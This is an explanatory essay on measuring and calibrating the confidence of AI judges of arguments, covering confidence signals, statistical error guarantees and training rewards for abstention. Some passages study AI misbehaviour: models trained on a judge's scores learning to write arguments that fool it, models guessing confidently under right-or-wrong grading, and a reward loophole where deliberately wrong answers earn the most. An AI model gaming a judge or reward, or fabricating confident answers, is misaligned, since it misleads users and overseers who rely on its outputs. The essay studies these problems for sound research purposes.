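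In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, for both an answer and a confidence. It picked a holding in 60% of the items where no listed holding was correct, with a mean stated confidence of 0.91 on those picks. Like the models of 2022, it was too reluctant to choose "none of these". Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, against 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items. The stated confidences were still somewhat useful, because abstaining below 0.90 removed many of the wrong picks. But 0.90 is an unusually high threshold, and finding it took labelled data.

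A judge of arguments can have the same problem if its rubric doesn't allow the answers "none of these objections works" or "I can't tell". A user who saw an average confidence of 0.91 would have little warning of this.

### Agreement across samples and presentation orders

Most models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same item. One way to measure confidence is to run the judge several times, take the most common verdict, and use its share of the runs as the confidence. If 8 of 10 runs give the verdict that a critique fails, the confidence is 0.8. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten runs take ten times as much compute as one. A related method, Simulated Annotators, has the judge imitate different human raters and measures how much the simulated raters agree.

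Agreement between runs measures how likely a judge is to give the same answer again. Suppose Opus 4 had a 95% chance of making the Aunt Dahlia mistake each time it rated Critique 1. There would be about a 60% chance that ten runs all made the mistake, and on average 95% of runs would agree on the wrong answer. More runs would only give a more precise estimate of the 95%.

This seems to happen often. When Tian and colleagues replaced stated confidence with agreement across ten runs, GPT-4o was still right on 50% of the pairs, and its ECE rose to 0.47. An ECE that high means nearly all ten runs usually agreed, whether right or wrong. Agreement gave a worse ECE than stated confidence for 9 of the 14 models. It gave a better ECE for DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models derived from it, perhaps because their long chains of reasoning vary more from run to run.

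When a judge compares two answers, one can also swap their order. Let p(A first) be the probability it gives A when A comes first, and p(A second) the probability it gives A when A comes second. The combined probability is the average,

½ × [p(A first) + p(A second)].

Suppose a judge gives A 0.95 when A comes first and 0.15 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, so the judge's apparent near-certainty was mostly a preference for whichever answer came first.

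Averaging over the two orders of a pair of arguments helps some judges more than others. In Li and colleagues' tests, it raised the AUROC of Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence from 0.82 to 0.91, because about half of the verdicts that changed with the order had a confidence of 0.9 or more. It did not improve Jev's AUROC, as Jev's confidence was already below 0.9 on 92 of the 95 pairs where its verdict changed. The method does not apply to a judge that rates one argument at a time, because there is no pair to swap.

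Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether a judge's verdict changes when it reads arguments for other verdicts. They have the judge write a case for each possible verdict, as if that verdict were correct. They then show it each case and record the token probability of every verdict. If "the critique fails" gets 0.95 after a case for failure and 0.85 after a case for success, its average is 0.90, and the verdict depends little on which case the judge has just read. If the second probability is 0.10 instead, the average drops to 0.525, because the verdict changes to match the case. The method counts a verdict as low in uncertainty if it is the only one whose average is above a threshold and it matches the judge's original choice. With n possible verdicts this takes n + n² calls, which is 6 for a yes-or-no question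 and 30 for a five-point scale.

For Critique 1, this would have made Opus 4 argue that the critique fails, and Opus 4 might then have detected its own mistake. Ordinary resampling never requires the model to argue the opposing case.

Qi and colleagues look for disagreement within a single answer. Their program measures how many reasoning steps support the verdict, how evenly the individual claims divide, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. A small statistical model trained on labelled verdicts turns these measurements, along with features such as the number of hedging words, into a confidence. The method needs no further calls to the judge, and its AUROCs were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91 on the three public benchmarks where token probability had failed. It works less well when there is no source to check against. Its AUROC was 0.46 on whether a text overpromises. It would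 probably also have missed the Aunt Dahlia error, since Opus 4's comments on strength and correctness both supported its rating.

### A linear probe on hidden states

A model's hidden states are the long lists of numbers it computes for every token at each layer. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested in *Calibrating LLM Judges* whether hidden states contain better information about a verdict than the judge's own words do. Their judges were eight open models that all reason before giving a verdict.

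Once the judge has written its verdict, the probe takes the hidden state h at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the model. It multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results,

q = w · h + b,

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. The researchers fitted the weights on 4,000 verdicts that they knew to be right or wrong. Half came from questions with objective answers and half from people's preferences between chatbot responses. Training minimised the Brier score. The judge itself did not change. The prompt told it to voice any uncertainty while reasoning, so the probe may partly be reading the effects of written hedges.

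The probe was compared mainly with the judge's stated confidence and with agreement across ten samples. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of each for two of the judges. Only the first two test sets come from the same source as the probe's training data.

| Judge and method | Objective answers | Preferences | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, stated | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
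| Llama 70B, ten samples | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Llama 70B, probe | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, stated | 0.108 | 0.194 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 32B, ten samples | 0.137 | 0.065 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 32B, probe | 0.028 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

The probe's calibration carried over well to JudgeBench but not to RewardBench, where its confidence was too low. Radharapu and colleagues point out that RewardBench is easy. Llama 70B judged 89% of it correctly, compared with 64% of JudgeBench, so a judge that is nearly always confident will look well calibrated on RewardBench. They suggest that the probe's caution is an advantage in fields like medicine, where a confident error can do serious harm. The caution also depends on the training method. In a separate comparison on three judges, training with cross-entropy, another common loss, instead of the Brier score improved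 calibration on RewardBench but worsened it on JudgeBench.

For abstention, though, the most important result is in the appendix, where the probe's AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. The probe beat every other method tested for five of them, but never by more than 0.02. For Llama 70B, its ECE was about half that of stated confidence, but its AUROC was 0.581, compared with 0.580. So the probe mostly made the confidence values more accurate without ranking the verdicts any better. That helps someone who wants to apply a threshold such as c/(1 + c) directly, but it does little to find the errors.

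The probe needs only one run of the judge, so it takes about a tenth as much compute as ten samples. But it needs access to hidden states, which companies rarely give for their best models, and a retrained judge may need a new probe. It also needs a set of verdicts known to be right or wrong, so it doesn't work where no ground truth is available. This is a serious limitation for philosophical arguments.

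### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence numbers from any of these sources with a single constant, T. For a yes-or-no verdict, it converts the confidence q into odds, q/(1 − q), raises the odds to the power 1/T (a square root when T = 2), and converts the result back into a confidence. A T above 1 moves confidence towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away.

| Verdict | Confidence | Odds | Odds at T = 2 | New confidence |
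|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99 | 9.95 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.55 |

A judge with a threshold of 0.9 would answer on verdicts 1 and 2 before scaling, but only on verdict 1 afterwards. If the original numbers were too high, that is an improvement. But temperature scaling is monotone, so the order stays the same for every T, and so does the AUROC, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove. (With three or more possible verdicts, temperature scaling can reorder items a little, because the top probability then also depends on how the rest is divided.)

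The usual way to choose T is to find the value that gives the best predictions on a calibration set. Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 worked for their feedback-trained models on three tests, but the best value can vary between tests. Li and colleagues found that the best T for Jev was 0.65 on RewardBench, 2.15 on JudgeBench and 4.45 on HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy. On new items, the fitted values improved Jev's probabilities on HaluEval but made them worse on the other two tests.

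It seems best to use labels from the task at hand, even if there are very few. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections for eight small judges on one type of task and applied them to another. Using a temperature T fitted on a different task made the Brier score worse in 13% of cases, and a more flexible correction with two constants made it worse in 34%. When T was fitted on 16 labelled items from the new task, the score got worse in only 9% of cases. Temperature scaling left the average AUROC at a mediocre 0.611.

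### What each signal can register

| Signal | Can register | Misses | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | A close call at the moment of the verdict | Mistakes already made in the reasoning | Access to token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Doubt the model can express when asked | Errors the model would defend | A line in the prompt |
| Repeated samples | Reasoning that could have gone either way | An error that every sample repeats | Several runs |
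| Swapped order | Verdicts that depend on position | An error made in both orders | Two runs and a pair to compare |
| Linear probe | Internal patterns that accompanied errors in the training data | Errors that leave no such pattern | Hidden states and labelled verdicts |

None of these methods would reliably have caught the Aunt Dahlia mistake. Token probabilities were not available for Opus 4. A model that calls a critique "devastating" would probably also have stated high confidence. Repeated samples would have helped only if the model had read the first premise correctly in some of them. Only Anthropic could have trained a probe, and it would have needed training data with similar enough errors.

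Most of the tests above also use questions with a checkable answer, which arguments often lack. The test closest to judging arguments is probably one by Li and colleagues, in which three judges looked for false claims in 200 general chatbot responses without a reference text. The judges agreed with the human labels on only 54% to 56% of the responses, close to chance, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's AUROC was 0.498, so no confidence threshold could have separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Incorrect labels may partly explain these results. A researcher rechecked 26 question-answering items from the same dataset on which both Jev and GPT-6 Astra had been marked wrong, and found that the evidence did not support the original label in 24 of them.

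## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

If experts have labelled some of a judge's verdicts as right or wrong, a user can check how often verdicts above a given confidence were right and set the threshold from that. With enough labels, this gives a statistical guarantee on selective error, even if the judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. But when confidence is a poor guide, the threshold has to be so strict that the judge abstains on most items.

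### How many labels a guarantee takes

The user first chooses a target for selective error, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, which could also be 5%. The target should depend on how much harm an error does. The judge then rates the calibration set, and the user records the judge's confidence on each item and whether the verdict matches the label. For each candidate threshold, the user counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. The user then keeps the most permissive threshold that passes a test.

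It isn't enough for the observed error rate to be below 5%, because a bad threshold can look good on a lucky sample. The usual test relies on an upper bound that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The bound is the highest true error rate that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing so few errors. Suppose a threshold accepts 59 calibration verdicts and all are right. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability of a clean record would be

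0.95^59 ≈ 0.048.

That is just under 5%, so the threshold passes. With 58 verdicts the probability would be 0.051, and the threshold would fail. One error raises the requirement to 93 accepted verdicts, and two errors raise it to 124. A target error rate of 1% requires 299 accepted verdicts with no errors.

Only accepted verdicts count, so a judge that abstains on half the items needs about 118 labelled items to produce 59 accepted verdicts. Cooper and colleagues estimate 5 to 15 minutes per short objection, so labelling 118 would take one expert roughly 10 to 30 hours.

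In practice the judge's error rate also has to be below the target. Judge B, from the earlier example, was wrong on 5% of the verdicts it gave at 0.95 confidence, so it would have at most a 5% chance of passing a test with a 5% target, however many labels the user collected. With a 10% target and 100 accepted verdicts, the test allows four errors, and B would pass about 44% of the time. With 200 accepted verdicts, it allows twelve, and B would pass about 80% of the time.

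Trying many thresholds also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If 20 thresholds all had true error rates of 5% and their results were independent, there would be up to a 64% chance that at least one passed this way. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same verdicts, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, a threshold needs 149 verdicts without an error to pass, instead of 59.

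Fixed-sequence testing usually loses less statistical power. The user lists the thresholds in advance, starts with a strict one, loosens it step by step and stops at the first failure. The user can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many candidates follow. The list shouldn't start too strictly, because a threshold that accepts only 40 calibration verdicts can't pass the test for a 5% error target even if all 40 are right.

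### A guarantee that holds for most calibration sets

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied fixed-sequence testing to judges that pick the better of two responses. In their confidence measure, Simulated Annotators, the judge sees five examples of one person's past choices and predicts that person's next choice. The judge does this for five people, and its confidence is the average probability it gives the favoured response. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.217 for ordinary token probability to 0.095, and raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Examples with randomly assigned choices brought the ECE down to 0.113, so most of the gain in calibration seems to have come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people.

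The system is a cascade. Mistral-7B, a cheap model, judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the item goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also below its threshold, the system abstains. Jung and colleagues test each judge's threshold only on calibration items that no earlier judge decided, and they split the permitted chance of failure equally among the three tests. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it meets the target whenever all three do.

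Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration items, allowed a 10% chance of failure, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table gives their results for comparing summaries of online posts, where the target was 90% agreement with the human majority.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, accepting any confidence of 0.9 or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
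| GPT-4-turbo, observed error below 10% on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| *Trust or Escalate* cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A threshold chosen so that the observed error only just meets the target fails about half the time. Adding the upper bound fixed this and reduced coverage only slightly, although the comparison isn't exact, since the cascade also used cheaper judges. On chatbot responses with an 85% target, the cascade covered 63.2% of items and met the target in 91.0% of splits, and GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the verdicts. The system also tended to abstain where people disagreed. On average, 90% of human raters sided with the majority on the items it accepted, compared with 82% on the items where it abstained.

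The guarantee is that for at least 90% of the calibration sets a user might draw, the selective error on new items from the same source will be within the target. An error is a disagreement with the majority of human raters, so if most raters accepted Critique 3 in the Aunt Dahlia case, a judge that accepted it would count as right, even if Brown better explains where the "ought" comes in.

### A guarantee on average

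SCOPE, the judge Badshah and colleagues used to test averaging over two presentation orders, aims for a weaker guarantee that requires fewer labels. It is meant to control the selective error, which they call the false discovery rate.

With a 10% error target, SCOPE adds 0.1 to a running total for each accepted calibration verdict that is right and subtracts 0.9 for each that is wrong. The user keeps the most permissive threshold that gives a total of at least 1, so that the total would stay above zero even after an error on one new item. Ten right verdicts with no errors are therefore enough, whereas the Clopper–Pearson test requires 29 for the same target at 95% confidence.

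Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE on half of 2,000 comparisons and tested it on the other half, repeating this over 1,000 random splits. With a target error rate of 10% on MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B gave verdicts on 25% of items and Llama-3.1-70B on 54%. Without abstention, their error rates would have been 27% and 25%. Across all four judges and three benchmarks, the mean selective error was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

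These means are so close to the target that many individual splits were probably above it. That would be consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration sets and new items. But a user has only one calibration set, and if the judge happens to do unusually well on it, the threshold will be too permissive for as long as the user keeps it.

SCOPE is one of a family of *conformal* methods, which assume that the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. With 99 calibration items, the new item therefore has a 95% chance of having one of the 95 smallest prediction errors among the 100. If the margin around the model's prediction is as wide as the 95th smallest calibration error, it will cover the new item's true value 95% of the time, for any model and any data distribution.

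This reasoning extends to choosing a threshold if the loss can move in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective error can move in either direction, because a looser threshold lowers it by letting in right verdicts and raises it by letting in wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) notes that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases.

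SCOPE's rule comes from an earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints, and doesn't quite deliver even the average guarantee. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case with 25 calibration items and a 20% target in which the average selective error is about 20.8%. (Wang was also the lead author of the earlier method.) They don't discuss SCOPE, but it uses the same rule. SCOPE's proof treats the new item as interchangeable with the calibration items even after the threshold is set, but the user chooses the threshold to fit only the calibration items.

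The excess is probably small when the calibration set is large. Angelopoulos bounds it by how far the threshold would move if one item were missing. With 1,000 calibration items and a 10% target, the bound is about 0.9 percentage points if dropping any one item moves the threshold by at most five places in the ranking. Wang and colleagues point out that this bound must be divided by coverage, so it becomes 1.8 points at 50% coverage. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a related result, in which the excess grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate thresholds and shrinks as the calibration set grows. It also proves that such an excess can't be eliminated in general without further assumptions.

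Wang and colleagues repair the rule by certifying a safe threshold on separate data and then loosening it by a limited number of steps, but this lowers coverage. On a test of common-sense questions with a 20% error target, Qwen2.5-32B answered almost everything with 16% errors under the original rule, and 78% of questions with 8% errors under the better of the two repaired versions. Older methods based on hypothesis testing, the family that *Trust or Escalate* belongs to, had higher coverage than that version in 51 of 60 comparisons. Their high-probability guarantee therefore looks like the better choice for a judge, especially as it is the one that applies to the user's own calibration set.

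### Searching over two thresholds

A judge may abstain only because it lacks information, in which case a web search could help. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built a judge of factual answers on this idea in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. The judge first rates an answer from memory. If its confidence is too low, it receives three search results and rates the answer again. If its confidence in the new verdict is below a second threshold, it abstains.

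With a 20% target, Qwen3-8B judging its own answers to questions people had typed into Google reached 82% coverage when given search results, compared with 7% from memory alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several sources, coverage rose from 5% to 74%. The search results account for only part of the HotpotQA gain, since coverage was already 57% when the researchers ran the second prompt without them. Asking the judge to check its own first verdict raised coverage only to 7%.

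The proof covers any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but in their main experiments Badshah and colleagues searched the calibration data for the pair with the highest coverage, which the proof doesn't allow for. A set of 1,000 calibration items can produce up to a million pairs. With a Bonferroni correction for that many, meeting a 5% target would require 328 accepted verdicts without an error instead of 59. They also report results with a similar correction, which reduced coverage at the 20% target from 82% to 5% on the Google questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA.

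They argue that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same items, and that one could guarantee coverage much closer to the uncorrected figures. That is plausible, and the average error stayed within the target in every configuration they tested. But the high coverage figures are experimental results that don't come with the guarantee the low figures have.

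The guarantee also depends on the labels. Here they came from another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference. When the researchers instead required an exact match with the reference, Qwen3-14B's coverage on the Google questions at a 15% error target fell from 56% to 0%, because correct answers worded differently counted as wrong. If the labelling model makes systematic mistakes, a judge that shares them will pass the test more easily.

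### What an average can hide

All three systems control an average over the accepted verdicts, so correct verdicts can offset wrong ones. At a target error rate of 25%, the most permissive threshold for Judge B would accept all 1,000 of its verdicts, since only 20% are wrong. That includes the 300 verdicts with a confidence of 0.45, which are wrong more often than right. A user who wants every accepted verdict to be worth giving needs a minimum confidence as well as a target for the average.

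A minimum confidence doesn't help with a blind spot. All 35 of B's errors at 0.95 could be on one kind of argument. Suppose 600 of the 700 verdicts at that confidence are on ordinary arguments, and all of them are correct. The other 100 are on arguments that report someone's moral beliefs, and only 65 of those are correct. The selective error is still 5%, but someone who asks about an argument like Aunt Dahlia's faces a 35% chance of error.

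More labels won't reveal this by themselves, because the test counts errors without checking which type of argument they are on. A random sample of 200 of these verdicts would contain about ten errors whether they were spread evenly or all on one type of argument, so the threshold would be equally likely to pass. Sorting the sampled errors by type of argument would show the difference.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right for more than 95% of the others.

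A 95% chance of being right on each individual case would be a better guarantee, but no useful method can provide it without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate a proof of this for numerical predictions. If a method gives each case such a guarantee under every possible distribution, its prediction intervals must be infinitely long on average for almost every case, except where exactly the same case comes up repeatedly. Past data contain no examples of exactly the case at hand, so unless we assume that similar cases behave similarly, it could be an exception. For a judge, the counterpart of an infinitely long interval would be to abstain, and because almost every argument it reads is new, it would have to abstain on nearly all of them.

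Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to meet it is to keep the overall error rate at or below 0.5%, because even if all the errors fell in a single group of that size, the group's error rate would be at most 5%. They prove that no method can do substantially better. Certifying with 95% confidence that a judge's error rate is at most 0.5% takes 598 accepted verdicts with no errors.

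Further assumptions can make the problem easier. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method that gets approximate guarantees by assuming the scores follow a mixture of distributions. Such an assumption would be hard to justify for arguments, where changing one word can turn a sound objection into a bad one.

### Groups named in advance

These impossibility results apply when the guarantee must hold for every possible group. Barber and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible for a restricted collection of groups, but they become harder to achieve as the collection becomes more complex.

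*Multicalibration*, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness, does something similar for confidence. It requires confidence to be calibrated within each group on a list, as well as overall. The groups can overlap, so the same argument might count as reporting a belief and as written by a language model. To achieve this, a program searches the calibration set for a group and a confidence level where the average confidence differs from the share of right verdicts. It then moves the confidence of those items to the observed share, and repeats until no gap is larger than some tolerance.

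If "reports someone's moral beliefs" is on the list, the program will find that B's 100 verdicts in this group have a confidence of 0.95 but are right 65% of the time, and it will lower their confidence to 0.65. If the other 600 verdicts are also on the list as a group, it will raise theirs to 1.00. A threshold of 0.9 then accepts the 600 and none of the errors. Temperature scaling cannot separate the two groups, because all 700 verdicts start with the same confidence.

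Each correction lowers the Brier score on the calibration set by the squared gap times the share of items affected. For the 100 verdicts, the reduction is 0.30² × 1/7, or about 0.013. The score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

Every group on the list needs enough labeled verdicts. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% in each of 20 groups, with 95% confidence that all 20 guarantees hold, a user would need to label 117 accepted verdicts from each group and find no errors. That is 2,340 labels in total, or fewer if the groups overlap, because a verdict can count toward every group it belongs to.

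The method also requires knowing which group a new argument belongs to. If the judge does the sorting, it could put an argument that confuses it in the wrong group. That probably wouldn't have happened with Critique 1, because Opus 4 correctly described the premise as a statement about what someone believes and went wrong only afterwards. The larger limitation is that someone has to think of the group in advance. Before seeing Opus 4's mistake, someone listing types of argument probably wouldn't have included "reports someone's moral beliefs".

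### Shift and selection

A guarantee from a calibration set applies to new items only if they come from the same source. Suppose B's error rate on reports of moral beliefs, its blind spot, stays at 35%, but these reports go from one seventh of the accepted verdicts to half. The selective error then rises from 5% to 17.5%. This increase can't be detected from B's confidence, which is still 0.95 on every verdict.

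Moderate shifts may do little damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on responses from one set of chatbots and tested it on responses from others. It still met an 85% target in 91.0% of splits, with 55% coverage. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, and the retrieval system's average error stayed within the target although many pages had changed. In both tests the judges and the general type of question stayed the same. Badshah and colleagues say that their thresholds need recalibrating after any change to the task, the judge or the model whose answers it rates.

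A change in the proportion of bad arguments can break a guarantee. Suppose a judge passes every sound argument and 1% of bad ones. If half the arguments in the calibration set are sound, about 1% of those the judge passes are bad. If a model then writes 200 bad arguments and one sound one, the judge will pass the sound one and, on average, about two bad ones. About two thirds of what it passes will be bad, even though it still rejects 99% of bad arguments.

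Selecting by the judge's score makes this worse, because the user doesn't look at a typical argument but at the one the judge likes best. If 1% of bad arguments fool the judge into giving a top score, the probability that a pool of 200 bad arguments contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

The chance that a pool contains a bad argument that fools the judge is about 10% for a pool of 10 and over 99% for a pool of 500. Whenever there is such an argument, picking the top score finds it. If the pool also contains one sound argument with an equally high score, and the user picks at random among the top scorers, the choice will be a bad argument 57% of the time.

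A confidence threshold doesn't filter out the arguments that fool the judge if the judge is as confident about them as about sound ones. A stricter threshold may even remove sound arguments and leave the misleading ones. Generating more arguments to find a better one also makes it more likely that one will fool the judge. A model trained on the judge's scores can learn to write such arguments, so their share can grow beyond 1%.

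One remedy is to calibrate on the winners. The user generates many separate pools as in actual use, has the judge pick the best argument from each, and has experts check only those. If the judge picks a winner from 59 pools and the experts find all 59 sound, the user can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future winners will be bad. With 200 arguments per pool, this takes 11,800 ratings from the judge but no more expert labels than the ordinary test. The guarantee holds only for winners of pools generated in the same way, so the user has to repeat the calibration when the pools get larger or the model that writes the arguments changes.

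## Training a model to say it does not know

A threshold can only use the confidence a judge already has. Training could make that confidence more informative or teach the judge to abstain without a threshold, but the most common training reward teaches models to guess instead. Nearly all the research on this problem is on models that answer questions, and its results may not hold for models that judge reasoning.

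### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of its best answer has an expected score of 0.6 if it gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Even a model that is 1% sure should answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. They call the proof trivial but argue that the result matters because developers tune models to score well on such tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a 10-point rubric, and an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains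 fabrications.

In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Repeated sampling would have easily revealed its uncertainty, but the model still answered every time.

Some of these errors originate in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a calibrated model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But such models often have usable confidence. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Later training could therefore have taught the model to abstain when its confidence was low, but rewards based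 only on whether an answer is right or wrong don't encourage this.

The incentive to guess is stronger for a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, because a random verdict is right about half the time, whereas a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. A judge trained only to agree with labels would score half a point less, on average, each time it abstained instead of guessing at random.

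### Penalties and three-way rewards

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

t/(1 − t).

This reverses the c/(1 + c) threshold formula to find the penalty c that produces the confidence threshold t the user wants. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4c, so it should answer if c is below 1.5 and abstain if c is higher.

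If the test states the threshold t, a single model can be best at every threshold by answering more freely when t is low and more cautiously when it is high. If the test keeps the penalty secret, whether a bold or a cautious model scores higher depends on the penalty. Stating the threshold also lets evaluators check a model without asking it for a confidence number, by raising t and seeing whether it abstains more and makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose this for benchmarks and leave open whether existing models would pass the check.

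A training reward can assign fixed values to three outcomes, such as +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Only the relative spacing of the values affects the threshold, which is the confidence above which the model should answer. Rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0 set the same 75% threshold as rewards of 1, 0 and −3, so a model that is 60% sure should abstain under either of these two schemes.

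To see how this changes a model, consider GRPO, a common form of the training that rewards each response relative to others to the same question. It reinforces responses that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. Suppose a model gives eight responses, of which three are right, three are wrong and two abstain. The table shows how far each type lies from the group's average. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which doesn't change the signs.)

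| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Penalty of 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | +1.75 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Right-or-wrong grading discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers. With a penalty of 3, training reinforces the abstentions. Each of the three right answers still gains more than an abstention, but the six attempts to answer have a combined total of −1.5, so the model shifts towards abstaining on questions like this one. With a penalty of 1, the model is exactly at the threshold because half its attempts to answer are right, so training neither encourages nor discourages abstaining.

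These rewards cannot reinforce an abstention that never occurs. If all eight responses attempt an answer, training can only favour some attempts over others. A model that almost never abstains may therefore need to imitate examples of abstention first.

### Correctness plus a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer together with a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

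y − (q − y)².

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model's reported confidence, q, equals its probability of being right, p. The expected reward is then p². A model that is 60% sure should report 0.6, for an expected reward of 0.36. Reporting certainty would lower that to 0.20. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of only 0.09, even if the model reported its confidence honestly.

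Here is the best response of a model that is 60% sure under each reward:

| Reward | Best response | Expected reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | Answer | 0.60 | Abstain: 0 |
| Penalty of 1 | Answer | 0.20 | Abstain: 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | Abstain | 0 | Answer: −0.60 |
| Penalty of 9 | Abstain | 0 | Answer: −3.00 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | Answer, with confidence 0.6 | 0.36 | Answer, with confidence 1: 0.20 |

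The Brier version never makes abstention the best response. Instead, the user decides when the model should abstain by applying a threshold to its reported confidence, and can choose any threshold without retraining the model.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an answer given with an honest confidence of 60% has an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the maximum. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration had this loophole. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome, another standard way to reward honest confidence, also brings the loophole back. The honest answer at 60% then has an expected reward of about −0.07, which is still less than the deliberately wrong answer earns.

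They tested the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, but they removed one or both from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
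|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as chance, and its calibration error equalled its error rate, as would happen if the model claimed certainty about everything. The Brier term fixed most of this on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement in AUROC matters more for abstention than the improvement in calibration, and it carried over to the other tests. Calibration carried over much less well, with an error of 0.21 on those tests compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA. On the unfamiliar tests, the model also gave incompatible answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

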